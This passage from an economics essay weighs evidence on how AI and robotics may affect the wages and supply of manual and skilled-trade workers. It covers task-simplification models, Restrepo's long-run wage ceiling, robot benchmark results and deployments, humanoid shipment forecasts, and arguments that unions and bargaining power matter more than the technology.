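Those figures assume that every worker uses AI and that learning to use it costs nothing. Using American survey data from 2024, Althoff and Reichardt estimate that adoption costs 28% of output for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly and 22% for the quarter who learn fastest. With these costs included, the wage ratio still falls by 15%, but the average wage gain shrinks from 28% to 0.3%, so AI mostly redistributes pay. Althoff and Reichardt expect the costs to fall as the technology matures.

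A smaller gap between high and low earners doesn't show what happens to tradespeople, many of whom earn middling wages. In the results by skill, all skills lose some value, but manual and mathematical skills lose the least and verbal skills the most. The language models predicted that AI would simplify writing, time management and judgement the most. They predicted the least simplification for equipment maintenance, repair and installation, which make up most of a cooling technician's work.

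In the model, construction and manufacturing occupations come to account for a larger share of all pay, while office and administrative jobs shrink. The occupations that gain the most jobs are often those whose relative pay falls most, because simplification lets in more people and their competition lowers pay. But the clearest examples are engineers, architects and scientists rather than electricians. These well-paid professions gain the largest share of jobs and have the largest fall in average pay.

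By contrast, the average pay of cleaners and building maintenance workers rises more in this model than that of any other group, while their numbers fall. This is probably because AI enables people to do better jobs that they could not have done before, so some cleaners leave and employers have to pay more to keep the rest. In the bargaining formula, their outside option improves. In Kording and Marinescu's model, office workers instead move down into physical jobs.

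Which flow is larger depends on what happens to the total number of office jobs, and the model is least reliable there. It has no unemployment, so everyone AI displaces finds another job at the going wage. Every change of occupation also carries the same one-off loss, equivalent to 29% of a year's pay, whether a bookkeeper becomes a cleaner or an electrician. The only other obstacle is the bookkeeper's lack of skill. The model leaves out licences and apprenticeships, so it overstates how easily people can enter the skilled trades.

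The ratings of AI are another weak point. Althoff and Reichardt got these ratings by asking language models released in 2024 and 2025 about generative AI. A chatbot that answers typed questions does little to simplify pipe-fitting, but the live guidance that Davidson and Hadshar expect might do much more.

Simplification could also slow itself down by reducing how much workers learn. In the model, people learn by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them, so they learn less from easier ones. Average technical skill falls from 3.40 to 3.23 on the seven-point scale, while manual skill barely changes, from 3.28 to 3.22. If the same happens in the trades, firms will have plenty of assistants who can follow instructions but fewer people who know what to do when the instructions are wrong. The remaining experts could then charge more.

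### Which part of the job the machine takes

Past changes in occupations are a better test of how simplifying work affects pay than forecasts are. Autor and Thompson followed 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018 and measured how much expertise each one required. They classed a task as expert if its description used rare, specialised words rather than everyday ones. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%, and when expertise fell, wages fell in proportion.

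The accounting clerks and inventory clerks from the previous section show the size of the effect. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks to computers, and their pay rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, and their pay fell by 13% while their numbers grew by 175%. Total pay therefore fell by about 5% for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks. Simplification created many jobs, but it was bad for people who were already inventory clerks in 1980 and wanted to keep their wage.

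Taxi drivers have been through the same change. They once earned part of their living from knowing the streets, and then satellite navigation gave that knowledge to everyone. Thompson described the result in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* as "lower wages, but many more drivers". This is the closest precedent for AI-guided manual work, because the software replaced what the driver knew and left the driving to a person. It also shows that a physical task gives workers little protection when most adults can already do it.

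Fitting pipe differs from driving in that respect, because most people still couldn't make a watertight joint even if software told them which pipe to replace. In Autor and Thompson's terms, the question for each trade is whether its expertise is mostly knowledge, as in fault-finding, or mostly manual skill. They include the skilled trades and contracting among the fields that AI tools could open to more people, though they assume that the newcomers would have appropriate training.

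Factory work shows that machines don't always take over the easy part of a job first. Autor and Thompson find that in the lower grades of assembly work, the repetitive movements were often the most expert part of the job. When machines took them over, expertise and wages fell and employment grew. An occupation can also lose its expert tasks first and its simple ones later. Amazon's inventory systems removed most of the thinking from warehouse work, and the company hired huge numbers of people to do what was left. Its robots may now remove the simple tasks and leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs.

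Changes in a trade's pay and employment can help show which force is acting on it. If demand for the trade grows, as the bottleneck argument predicts, both pay and jobs should rise. If simplification is letting more people in, jobs should rise while pay falls relative to other work. Crowding-in would produce much the same pattern, but the newcomers would come from shrinking occupations and the work itself would be no easier.

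Automation need not lower pay, even when it changes a job substantially. The Minneapolis Fed article *How much of your job will AI take over?* describes research in which workers switch occupations to make better use of their skills as tasks change, and wages rise on average in occupations with automated tasks. This average can hide exceptions such as inventory clerks.

### How quickly people can enter manual work

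Both arguments require people to change jobs in large numbers, and in ordinary times they seldom do. Althoff and Reichardt report that 90% of American workers stay in the same occupation from one year to the next, and 94% stay in the same broad occupational group, of which there are 22. If 6% of the 101 million people outside the main manual groups left their group in a year and all of them took manual jobs, the manual workforce would grow by about 10%. The actual flow is far smaller, because most people who change groups move to other office work, and some manual workers leave manual work.

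But these rates describe people who mostly had a job to stay in. A laid-off claims processor whose occupation is shrinking can't weigh a new job against keeping the old one. The 29% switching cost comes from the same kind of data, so it probably reflects people's reluctance to leave a job that still exists more than how they would behave if it disappeared.

How quickly new entrants could hold down pay depends on the kind of manual work. A commercial lorry licence takes weeks of training, whereas apprentice electricians and plumbers in the United States usually train for four or five years. Most states also require them to pass an exam before they can work unsupervised. Someone who started in 2025 or 2026 will qualify around 2030, so even a rush into trade schools now would add hardly any qualified electricians before then.

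After that, the effect would still build slowly. If a career in a trade lasts about 40 years, the trade has to recruit about 2.5% of its workforce each year to stay the same size. Doubling the intake would therefore enlarge the trade by about 2.5% a year once the extra apprentices qualified, or about 12.5% after five years. At the elasticity of demand of 1.34 that Liu and colleagues use, pay would then be about 8% lower than otherwise. This rough arithmetic suggests that entry could wear away a trades premium over a decade rather than a year or two.

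Apprentices would feel the competition before qualified workers do, because they are paid from the start and a contractor with ten applicants for each place doesn't need to raise the starting wage. Qualified electricians might even gain for a while, since each would have more help. Age also limits who enters the skilled trades. Althoff and Reichardt find that AI's effects vary most among older workers, who have already invested in an occupation and have less time to benefit from a costly change. A 55-year-old accountant is much more likely to become a van driver than to spend five years training as an electrician.

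New entrants could skip the long training if AI simplified the work enough that employers no longer needed fully trained people. Job advertisements suggest that AI is already having this effect in some occupations. Althoff and Reichardt measured how much specialised vocabulary American job postings contained, and compared occupations that they expect AI to simplify more with those that they expect it to simplify less. By this measure, the expertise required in the two groups moved together until ChatGPT was released in late 2022. It has since fallen in the first group relative to the second, and the gap had reached 0.4 standard deviations by early 2026. Wording is an imperfect measure of expertise, because employers may also have started writing their advertisements with AI.

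That evidence mostly concerns office work. In the same ratings, repair and installation are among the skills that AI simplifies least, so requirements should fall mainly in jobs that involve writing and judgement. The experiments that led Althoff and Reichardt to include simplification also tested mainly desk work, such as professional writing and consulting, where weaker performers gained more from AI than stronger ones. A novice electrician's poor connection can start a fire, which is far more serious than the hour lost to a novice consultant's poor draft, so an employer, an insurer or a licensing board has reason to demand a qualified person even when the software's advice is usually right.

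Licences do less to protect tradespeople from customers who do the work themselves. A homeowner who can point a phone at a dripping tap and follow an AI's instructions may not call a plumber. This competition would start with the small, simple jobs and leave plumbers with the harder ones. By Autor and Thompson's logic, the average plumber would then be more expert and better paid, but there might be fewer plumbers, and apprentices would lose the easy jobs they learn on.

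## The case that robots will end the scarcity

A plumber takes about five years to train and won't work for less than other jobs pay. Neither limit applies to robots. Once a machine can do a plumber's job, factories can build as many as employers will buy, and a plumber's pay cannot stay far above the cost of running the machine. An economist can hold this view and still accept the bottleneck argument for the next ten or twenty years, because the dispute is about when robots will be able to do manual work.

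### The ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models where this leads in the long run. His economy consists of many kinds of work, each of which people or computers can do. Reproducing an hour of human work takes more computing for some tasks than for others. Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) eventually makes that amount finite for every task, and that the economy's total computing power grows without limit. He includes physical work by supposing that computers can control whatever machines a job needs, and he counts their energy use together with the computing.

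Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. His examples of bottleneck work include sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods, so builders, electricians and lorry drivers do bottleneck work. Hospitality is one of his examples of supplementary work. As long as only people can do a bottleneck task, its price rises while everything else becomes more plentiful. Eventually the price is high enough to justify using computing for the task, however much it takes, so computers end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work.

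From then on, an hour of human work is worth the computing it saves:

wage = output added by one unit of computing × computing needed to reproduce the hour

Wages stay above zero but stop rising with the economy. Suppose all human work is equivalent to 1 unit of computing. When the economy's computers also supply 1 unit, workers receive half of all income. When computers supply 99 units, workers receive 1% of it, though their pay is unchanged. Labour's share of income therefore tends to zero as computing grows. Hotel staff and other supplementary workers may keep their jobs, but only because they earn less than it would cost to replace them.

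In this model, the bottleneck premium is temporary. If AI methods improve slowly and computing is plentiful, workers earn extra for doing tasks the economy needs and machines can't yet do. When machines master the last of those tasks, pay drops suddenly to the cost of the computing that replaces the workers. If computing is scarce instead, wages adjust gradually and total wages rise throughout. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, likens the temporary premium to what electricians, plumbers and cooling technicians earned in 2026. On that reading, Restrepo and the economists who expect manual work to become scarcer disagree only about how long the scarcity lasts.

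Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up with lower total wages than before AGI. Some of them could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them at least as much to stay out of the zone. He concedes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with everyone else for land or other scarce resources. The argument covers only total wages, so wages in a single trade could still fall.

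Assumed figures show how low the ceiling could be. A robot that costs $30,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for three years costs $2.50 an hour, before upkeep and power. If it works at half human speed, the employer pays $5 for as much work as a person does in an hour. Robots that sometimes fail also need someone to watch them. The next table is based on one supervisor, paid $30 an hour, looking after ten robots, which adds $3 to each robot-hour.

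| Robot's speed compared with a person | Cost per human-hour of work | Cost with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Same speed | $2.50 | $5.50 |
| Half | $5.00 | $11.00 |
| A quarter | $10.00 | $22.00 |
| A seventh | $17.50 | $38.50 |

In the wage formula, the electrician produces $50 an hour and earns $32, and the employer does better with a robot if the robot would bring in more than $20 an hour. The half-speed robot with a supervisor would bring in $39, so the electrician's job disappears. The robot that works at a seventh of human speed would bring in only $11.50, which lowers the electrician's wage by $1.15. Both robots cost $30,000, so how fast robots work and how often they need help matter more than their price.

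### Objections to the ceiling

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question both the end state Restrepo describes and the route to it in *Discussion*, their reply to the paper. Restrepo assumes that doubling people and computing doubles output. They object that materials such as rare earth minerals could run short however capable AI becomes. Robots need these minerals for the magnets in their motors. They also point out that people spend a larger share of their money on health care and entertainment as they get richer, and that some customers pay to have a human do the work, as in professional sport. That could protect carers, but few people would pay extra for a human plumber.

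They also doubt that workers are sure to gain. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers have lost pay when machines took over the most expert part of their jobs. He also assumes that workers are paid what they add to output, but Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to pay them less.

Their remaining objection is that AI can't replace people at many tasks until its cost falls, because it would cost far more than they do even where it could do the work in principle. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would stay cheaper in many of them for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They add that the yearly gain in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013,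 though better algorithms have made up for much of that. This objection matters most to a 30-year-old electrician, since a ceiling that arrived in 2070 would not affect her pay.

In the example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, computers take over physical work after about 92 years, some 80 years later than cognitive work. Physical work is assumed to take ten million times as much computing as cognitive work, and computing to grow by about 22% a year, so the gap is the time computing takes to grow ten-million-fold. If computing doubled every year, the gap would be about 23 years.

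The example illustrates well why office work would be automated before manual work, but its dates are much less reliable than the gap. It uses 10^22 operations as the computing available in a year, but the note's introduction gives that number as the world's capacity per second. With that corrected, computers could take over the physical task after about six years instead of 92. However, the example's economy has only half a million workers, and a realistic workforce would push the date back by decades.

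The note also describes a world in which manual workers never reach the ceiling. If no amount of computing could reproduce some essential physical task, and physical work always earned a fixed share of income, the people doing it would keep that share permanently. Nobody has shown that such a task exists, and robotics research can establish only what machines have achieved so far.

### How robots learn a task

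Most robots at work today repeat movements that an engineer programmed and don't learn anything. An arm in a car plant welds the same joint thousands of times and depends on the frame being in the right place. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, puts the number of industrial robots in use in 2025 at 5 million, up 9% in a year.

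A learned controller takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon in the bin", and produces the arm's next movements. Developers usually start with a model that already relates pictures to text and train it on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. They then adjust it with several hours of recordings of the particular job. Roboticists call the result a vision-language-action model. According to Epoch AI, every leading company working on the hardest household and factory tasks now starts from a model with this kind of broad training.

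The crucial property is transfer, the ability of a robot that has learned to fold towels in one room to fold shirts in another. Without it, an employer has to pay to train the robot for each new job, and a purpose-built machine is usually the better buy. Epoch AI concludes that poor transfer holds robots back more than low speed does. A slow robot can compensate by working 20 hours a day.

### Success rates and speed in tests

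Company videos typically show a robot's best attempt, so controlled tests are better evidence. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, tested four publicly available models on moving spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another with the same robot arm. He first trained each model on about 13 hours of demonstrations, because none could do the job without them. The operator did not know which model was running. A person steering the arm by remote control averaged 10.5 seconds per item, while the two best models averaged about 77 seconds, including delays from failures. The best model got through 13.8% as much work as the person.

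People are faster with their own hands than with a remote-controlled arm, so the gap between a robot and an ordinary warehouse worker is wider than the sevenfold gap in the test. But Arkhangelskiy used each model's standard training recipe, and a company preparing a robot for one warehouse would tune it much more carefully, which could narrow the gap.

The test also shows that the arm can work seven times faster when a person controls it, so better software could speed up robots that employers already own. Until it does, employers could have people control the robots. A worker in a low-wage country who steers a robot in an American warehouse competes with American warehouse workers just as an office worker who moves into warehouse work does.

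Models do much worse at tasks their developers did not prepare them for. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a test of everyday common sense in handling objects, no model without extra training succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. They scored near zero on tasks that depended on judging what the surrounding space allowed. Models with different designs tended to fail in the same ways, so switching suppliers would not help much.

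Robots do better when they are trained for the specific job. *LM-X* (2026) reports tests of seven tasks on four kinds of real robot, with 20 attempts at each. The developers' own model succeeded 73.5% of the time on average, while two leading rivals trained on the same demonstrations succeeded 50.7% and 36.4% of the time. Those rates are far below the 99% or more that robots achieve picking goods in warehouses, where the employer controls the setting.

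Small differences in reliability become large ones over a long job. If a repair takes 50 steps and a robot gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake 61% of the time. At 95%, it does so 8% of the time. A robot that detects a mistake can often try again, but some mistakes in a house, such as drilling through a water pipe, can't be undone.

A newer approach replaces special robot models with general-purpose AI models of the kind that power chatbots. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had such models control two robot arms directly. The model receives pictures from three cameras, chooses a position, angle and opening for each gripper, and repeats this with new pictures for up to 40 moves. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on six tasks, including stacking bowls, filling a safe and capping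 a pen, and gave partial credit for completed steps. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 48.4%, mostly from partly completed tasks.

### Factories, warehouses and homes

The most capable robots in regular use are in warehouses. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy boxes faster than people do. But Vulcan can hardly move around, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right spot. *ROSA* (2026), a paper on running fleets of robots, describes Amazon workers on call to step in when a robot fails or cannot determine what to do.

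Factories mostly use general-purpose robots to carry parts and load machines. At the car-parts maker Schaeffler, Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit costs $10 to $25 an hour to rent, compared with about $20 for an entry-level employee, according to IIoT World. Digit works inside a plastic cage for safety, and the employee who used to do its job moved to inspection work.

But humanoids are still slow. The Chinese maker UBTech said in January 2026 that its latest model was at most half as efficient as a person, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. The company aims for 80% by 2027, VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* reports, but people still have to change the robot's hands between tasks. If Digit were also half as fast as a person, renting it would cost $20 to $50 for the work a person does in an hour, so it would be no cheaper than the employee.

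Some companies report better results. Eight robots from the Chinese maker Agibot ran around the clock for six days in June 2026 on a tablet production line, and the company says they sorted good products from bad without error, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that robots from the sewing-technology firm Aitu separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, and that Aitu expects each robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. That success rate covers one product category and one type of fabric. Both claims are plausible for narrow jobs in a prepared setting, where independent evidence also shows robots doing well.

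Robots can do parts of many household chores but few whole ones. Epoch AI reports that Physical Intelligence's robots fold T-shirts successfully 95% of the time and jeans 75% of the time, and that they have folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten paying business customers in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. No robot has cleaned a whole kitchen or taken a full rubbish bag out of its bin and tied it.

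### Driverless taxis and lorries

Automation has advanced further in driving than in any other common manual job. Epoch AI rates moving around as the most mature ability in robotics, because a robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver, and thousands of driverless lorries from Caterpillar and Komatsu haul ore at remote mines. Small robots and drones make deliveries in limited areas of several countries.

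Driverless lorries on public roads are at an earlier stage. In 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless lorries, then put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer. Long motorway trips between depots are the easiest to automate. Delivering a washing machine by van and carrying it up a staircase is harder for a robot, even though the job takes a person no more training. How fast driverless vehicles spread also depends on local rules, which drivers' unions are campaigning to tighten.

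### Which manual jobs are nearest

| Work | What robots do in 2026 | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking and unloading | Simple, repeated tasks at near-human speed | Unusual items, moving machines around |
| Driving | Taxis in some cities, lorries in mines | Most roads, loading, delivery to the door |
| Factory assembly | Welding, carrying parts, loading machines | Flexible parts, long sequences, exceptions |
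| Cleaning and laundry | Floors, towels, napkins | Varied rooms and belongings |
| Repair in old buildings | Inspection by drone, single construction steps | Nearly all of the repair |
| Hands-on care | Moving supplies and wheelchairs along known routes | Nearly all contact with the patient |

Robots will probably reach driving and warehouse jobs first, and those workers are also the easiest to replace with other people, because laid-off office workers can move into these jobs quickly. Electricians have years of protection from both robots and new workers.

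Two of Epoch AI's test cases show how far robots are from doing repair work. The first, connecting cables inside a computer case, resembles a repair because the space is cramped and the cables bend. No robot has attempted the whole task. The second is assembling flat-pack furniture. In the best attempt, a robot at Berkeley held planks in place while a person drove the screws. Repairs in an old house are harder than either task, because the electrician often doesn't know what is behind the wall until she opens it.

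Care raises different difficulties. A robot that washes a frail patient must handle a moving body without hurting it, and some patients will want a person even if the robot is safe. Restrepo doubts that this preference would last if the machine were much better than any human carer. But robots can take over fetching and carrying in hospitals long before they reach that level, which would let each care worker look after more patients.

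### The dispute over speed

Robots have much less data to learn from than language models do. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the gap at 100,000 years, which is about how long a person would need to read the text that trains a large language model. He proposes using conventional engineering to build robots that do useful work, so that they collect data on the job, as driverless taxis do.

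Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks much of the data is the wrong kind. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, also from 2025, he argues that people handle things by touch, with about 17,000 sensors in each hand, while most companies train robots on video. Video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses. On this view, more of the same data will not produce a robot that can feel whether a pipe thread has caught.

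Leet and colleagues provide some evidence against Brooks. In the bowl-stacking task, the bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper's reading was the same whether it held a bowl or nothing. The weaker models often misread it and tried again to grasp bowls they already held. The five stronger models lifted the gripper and checked the camera image, and they completed the task in at least 70% of attempts, against at most 25% for the weaker ones. So better reasoning can partly make up for missing touch. It is an open question whether it can do the same for a pipe thread, where the camera can't see the part that matters.

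The best evidence for rapid progress comes from the same study, in which the top score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The fastest model completed 54 steps an hour in September, up from 12 in July, and the lowest cost per step fell from $2.36 to $0.38 in 55 days. If costs kept falling at close to that rate, what Thompson and colleagues expect to take decades would take a few years.

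Four months is a short record, though, and the score can't keep doubling, because another doubling would bring it close to 100%. The last part of a task may also be the hardest. When the models had to stand two bottles upright at the edge of the arm's reach, they righted one bottle in 6 of 180 attempts and never both. No model is yet both fast and cheap. The fastest costs about $245 an hour to run at the prices Leet and colleagues report. The cheapest costs about $5.50 an hour but takes four minutes per step, while a person could place an object in a safe in a few seconds.

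Robot hardware is getting cheap faster than robot control is getting reliable. Epoch AI lists the Chinese humanoid Unitree G1 at $13,500 and 1X's home robot Neo at $20,000, or $500 a month. At the monthly rate, running a Neo for 4,000 hours a year would cost $1.50 an hour. But most humanoids work for only a few hours before they need a fresh battery, and a person appears to have been steering Neo in a demonstration of it watering plants.

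AI could also speed up robotics research. Leet and colleagues describe a July 2026 Anthropic study in which AI models controlled simulated robots more reliably by writing code and training controllers than by issuing each movement themselves. If progress in programming, where AI is strongest, carries over to robotics in this way, the automation of manual work would catch up with that of office work faster than past progress in robotics suggests.

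AI cannot yet speed up testing on real machines. In another study that Leet and colleagues describe, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outperformed all 40 published robot controllers in simulation. But on real arms it repeatedly gave unsafe commands that damaged the hardware, and the researchers stopped after 33 trials.

### Counts and forecasts

Humanoid shipments are small but growing quickly. The industry shipped more than 13,000 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* reports that Agibot shipped about 9,700 in the first half of 2026, over 43% of the market, which implies a world total of about 22,500. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry group's count of more than 40,000 from China alone in the same six months. The counts probably differ because their sources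 define humanoids differently.

Most of these robots don't replace workers. Counterpoint Research, the firm behind the lower count, reports that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, compared with 556,000 industrial robots, according to the German research institute MERICS.

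Analysts' forecasts for humanoid robots have risen quickly. Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, 2026). In January 2024 Goldman Sachs quadrupled its forecast for 2035 to 1.4 million robots a year (Interesting Engineering, *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check*, 2026). The research firm Omdia expects annual shipments of more than a million by the early 2030s. IFR forecasts that installations of fixed and conventional machines will grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

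Even Goldman's figure would only modestly increase the supply of manual labour. Suppose each robot lasts three years and works 4,000 hours a year at half human speed, so that it does the work of one full-time person. Three years of shipments at 1.4 million a year would do the work of 4.2 million people. If all of those robots went to the United States, they would add the equivalent of about 7% to the 61 million people in the broad manual groups. In the two-input economy with an elasticity of 0.5, once AI has quadrupled intelligence work, a 7% increase in physical work lowers manual pay by less than 3%.

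That conclusion depends on growth slowing. Getting from 50,000 robots in 2026 to 1.4 million in 2035 takes growth of about 45% a year, and shipments are growing much faster than that in 2026. If they doubled every year, they would pass 25 million in 2035. Forecasters can't tell from the sales figures which path is right, because most buyers so far have wanted robots for shows and research. Sales to employers will depend on whether the robots become reliable.

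AI researchers' predictions vary with the question. In October 2023 the group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answers should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that respondents had no firm view. The questions also didn't separate manual work from other work, and the answers predate most of the progress described above.

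### What industrial robots did to local wages

The best-measured example of how robots affect pay comes from the fixed robots of the past. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, some with many jobs in industries that were adopting robots, such as car making, and others with few. A booming local factory might buy robots and hire people at the same time, which would hide any harm, so the researchers used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to isolate the technology's effect.

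"Robots and Jobs" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages by 0.42% and the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points. These figures allow for the benefit other areas get from cheaper goods. The losses were largest in factory jobs and among people without a college degree. The robots in the study could do only a few things in settings built around them, but they still reduced what workers could earn, partly because more people were looking for other local jobs.

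At the current pace, robots would have a small effect on wages. American factories installed almost 38,500 industrial robots in 2025, or about 0.24 per thousand workers in the whole economy. If the old estimate still held and no robots wore out, a year of installations would lower average wages by about 0.1%. Wages would fall several times as much in an area with a large car plant. Robots that could move between jobs might do more damage, because the workers they displaced would find robots in their next job too.

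The effects were different in Germany, which uses many more robots per worker. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in 2021 that robots reduced factory employment, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Many factory workers stayed with their employer and moved to other tasks, and those most affected were young people whom factories no longer hired. One possible reason is that German unions and works councils could bargain over what happened to workers whose tasks robots took over.

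## The case that unions, law and job supply matter more than AI

Some economists see the contrast between German and American factories as a sign that workers' power when a machine arrives matters more than the machine itself.

Bivens and Zipperer (2024) make this case in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with close ties to trade unions. They argue that technology makes the economy more productive, while unions, minimum wages and the unemployment rate mostly determine who gets the extra income. They say AI threatens workers only where employers already have more bargaining power than workers.

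### How much choice employers have over pay

The argument depends on how labour markets work. In a perfectly competitive market, employers who pay less than the going rate lose staff and those who pay more lose money, so only one wage fits a given level of employment. An economist who assumes such a market looks for a change in supply or demand when a group's pay falls, and new technology is an obvious possible cause.

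Bivens and Zipperer think changing jobs is too hard for competition to fix a single possible wage for each job. People have to find an opening, rearrange childcare and perhaps move house. Suppose a warehouse worker produces $24 an hour and would leave for another job only if paid less than $17. At either $18 or $23, the worker stays and the employer makes a profit, so a union or a minimum wage can raise pay without eliminating the job. Bivens and Zipperer point out that researchers often find no significant loss of jobs after large increases in the minimum wage, which is hard to explain if only one wage is possible.

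### Productivity, unemployment and pay

Bivens and Zipperer compared American business cycles since the Second World War and found that unemployment was lower when productivity grew faster, which is evidence against the idea that technology destroys jobs overall. They also found that as the five recessions before the pandemic began, growth in actual output fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while growth in what the economy could produce slowed by only 0.4 points. People lost jobs because customers spent less, and governments can reverse that with lower interest rates or public spending. American unemployment fell from 6.7% in December 2020 to below 4% a year later, after two large spending packages.

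Bivens and Zipperer's best example is the late 1990s, when businesses adopted the internet, productivity growth jumped, and wages rose for most workers because unemployment was low. Between 2021 and 2023, young workers without degrees similarly won large pay rises by moving to better-paid jobs. Bivens and Zipperer also compare rich countries that had access to the same technology. Since 2000, the employment rate of people with only a high-school education has fallen sharply in the United States but not in the other G7 countries.

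This is good evidence that ordinary technological change does not cause mass unemployment, but weaker evidence about AI. In 2024 Bivens and Zipperer treated one extra percentage point of annual productivity growth as the most optimistic projection. That would return the United States to the pace of the post-war decades. An economy in which AI quadruples intelligence work would be far outside their data.

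Full employment also doesn't stop displaced office workers from crowding into manual jobs. In Kording and Marinescu's model, wages eventually fall even though everyone has a job. And manual workers did well in the late 1990s only in absolute terms, because the college wage premium was still rising.

### The decline of worker power

Union membership in the United States fell from about 20% of employees in 1983 to about 10% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Stansbury and Summers (*The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, 2020) argue that the loss of worker power explains several economic trends. Using data on individuals, industries and states, they find that lower worker power goes with lower wages, a larger share of income for profits, and a lower unemployment rate at which inflation stays steady. The last result makes sense if workers with little power can't push up pay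 even when jobs are plentiful.

The main rival explanation is that companies gained monopoly power over their customers. This could explain high profits and a falling wage share, but Stansbury and Summers find it hard to reconcile with the large falls in unemployment and inflation over the same period, according to the Brookings Institution's summary, *Declining worker power and American economic performance*.

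Their results are associations, and they don't rule out technology as one reason workers lost power. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, argue that technological change, globalization and the loss of factory jobs all reduced labour's share mainly by making it more costly to lose a job. If so, technology can lower pay even at firms that don't adopt it.

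The Stansbury and Summers result also complicates Bivens and Zipperer's advice to keep unemployment low. In the late 2010s the United States had its lowest unemployment in about fifty years, but pay grew slowly. Job supply may not be enough to raise pay if employers have alternatives to meeting workers' demands.

### The threat to automate

*Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020) models that fallback. At the start of each period, an employer with an unfilled job learns what automating it would cost. If the robot would be worth more than that, the employer buys it and withdraws the job. Otherwise the employer advertises the job, and if a suitable worker turns up, the two bargain over the wage. If nobody does, the job stays open and the employer may automate it in the next period.

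In this model an unfilled job has value to the employer, partly because the employer might later fill it with a robot. The employer is therefore more willing to turn down a worker who asks for too much, which lowers the wage even if the employer never uses a robot.

Workers would normally gain in a boom because employers compete for them. But a robot's output is also worth more in a boom, so employers automate more of their unfilled jobs, and the threat of automation grows just as workers' other job offers improve. Employers also create more jobs, since they may be able to automate the ones they can't fill. As a result, employment rises strongly but pay hardly moves.

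Leduc and Liu fitted their model to American data from 1985 to 2018. In both the data and the model, the number of vacancies per unemployed person fluctuated about 40 times as much as real wages. When they removed automation from the model, that figure dropped to about 9. Reducing workers' share of the bargain instead, with no robots, had a much weaker effect.

Leduc and Liu chose the model's parameters to fit those data, so the figure of 40 is not independent confirmation. They also used no data on robots, so the model shows only that a threat of automation could explain sluggish pay. All workers in the model are identical, and employers can automate only vacant jobs. A version in which employers could automate filled jobs fitted the data much worse. The boom of 2021 to 2023 also fits the theory poorly, because pay rose quickly in the low-wage jobs where employers were shortest of staff.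 One possible reason is that few restaurants or care homes could credibly threaten to use robots.

Research on individual workers gives some support to the idea that the threat of automation lowers pay. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) compared American pay across occupations using an index of how easily machines could do each one. Pay was lower and rose less with experience in the more threatened occupations, and the effect was larger in labour markets with more union members. But the index is a rough measure of what employers actually threaten, and other pressures could be lowering pay in the same occupations.

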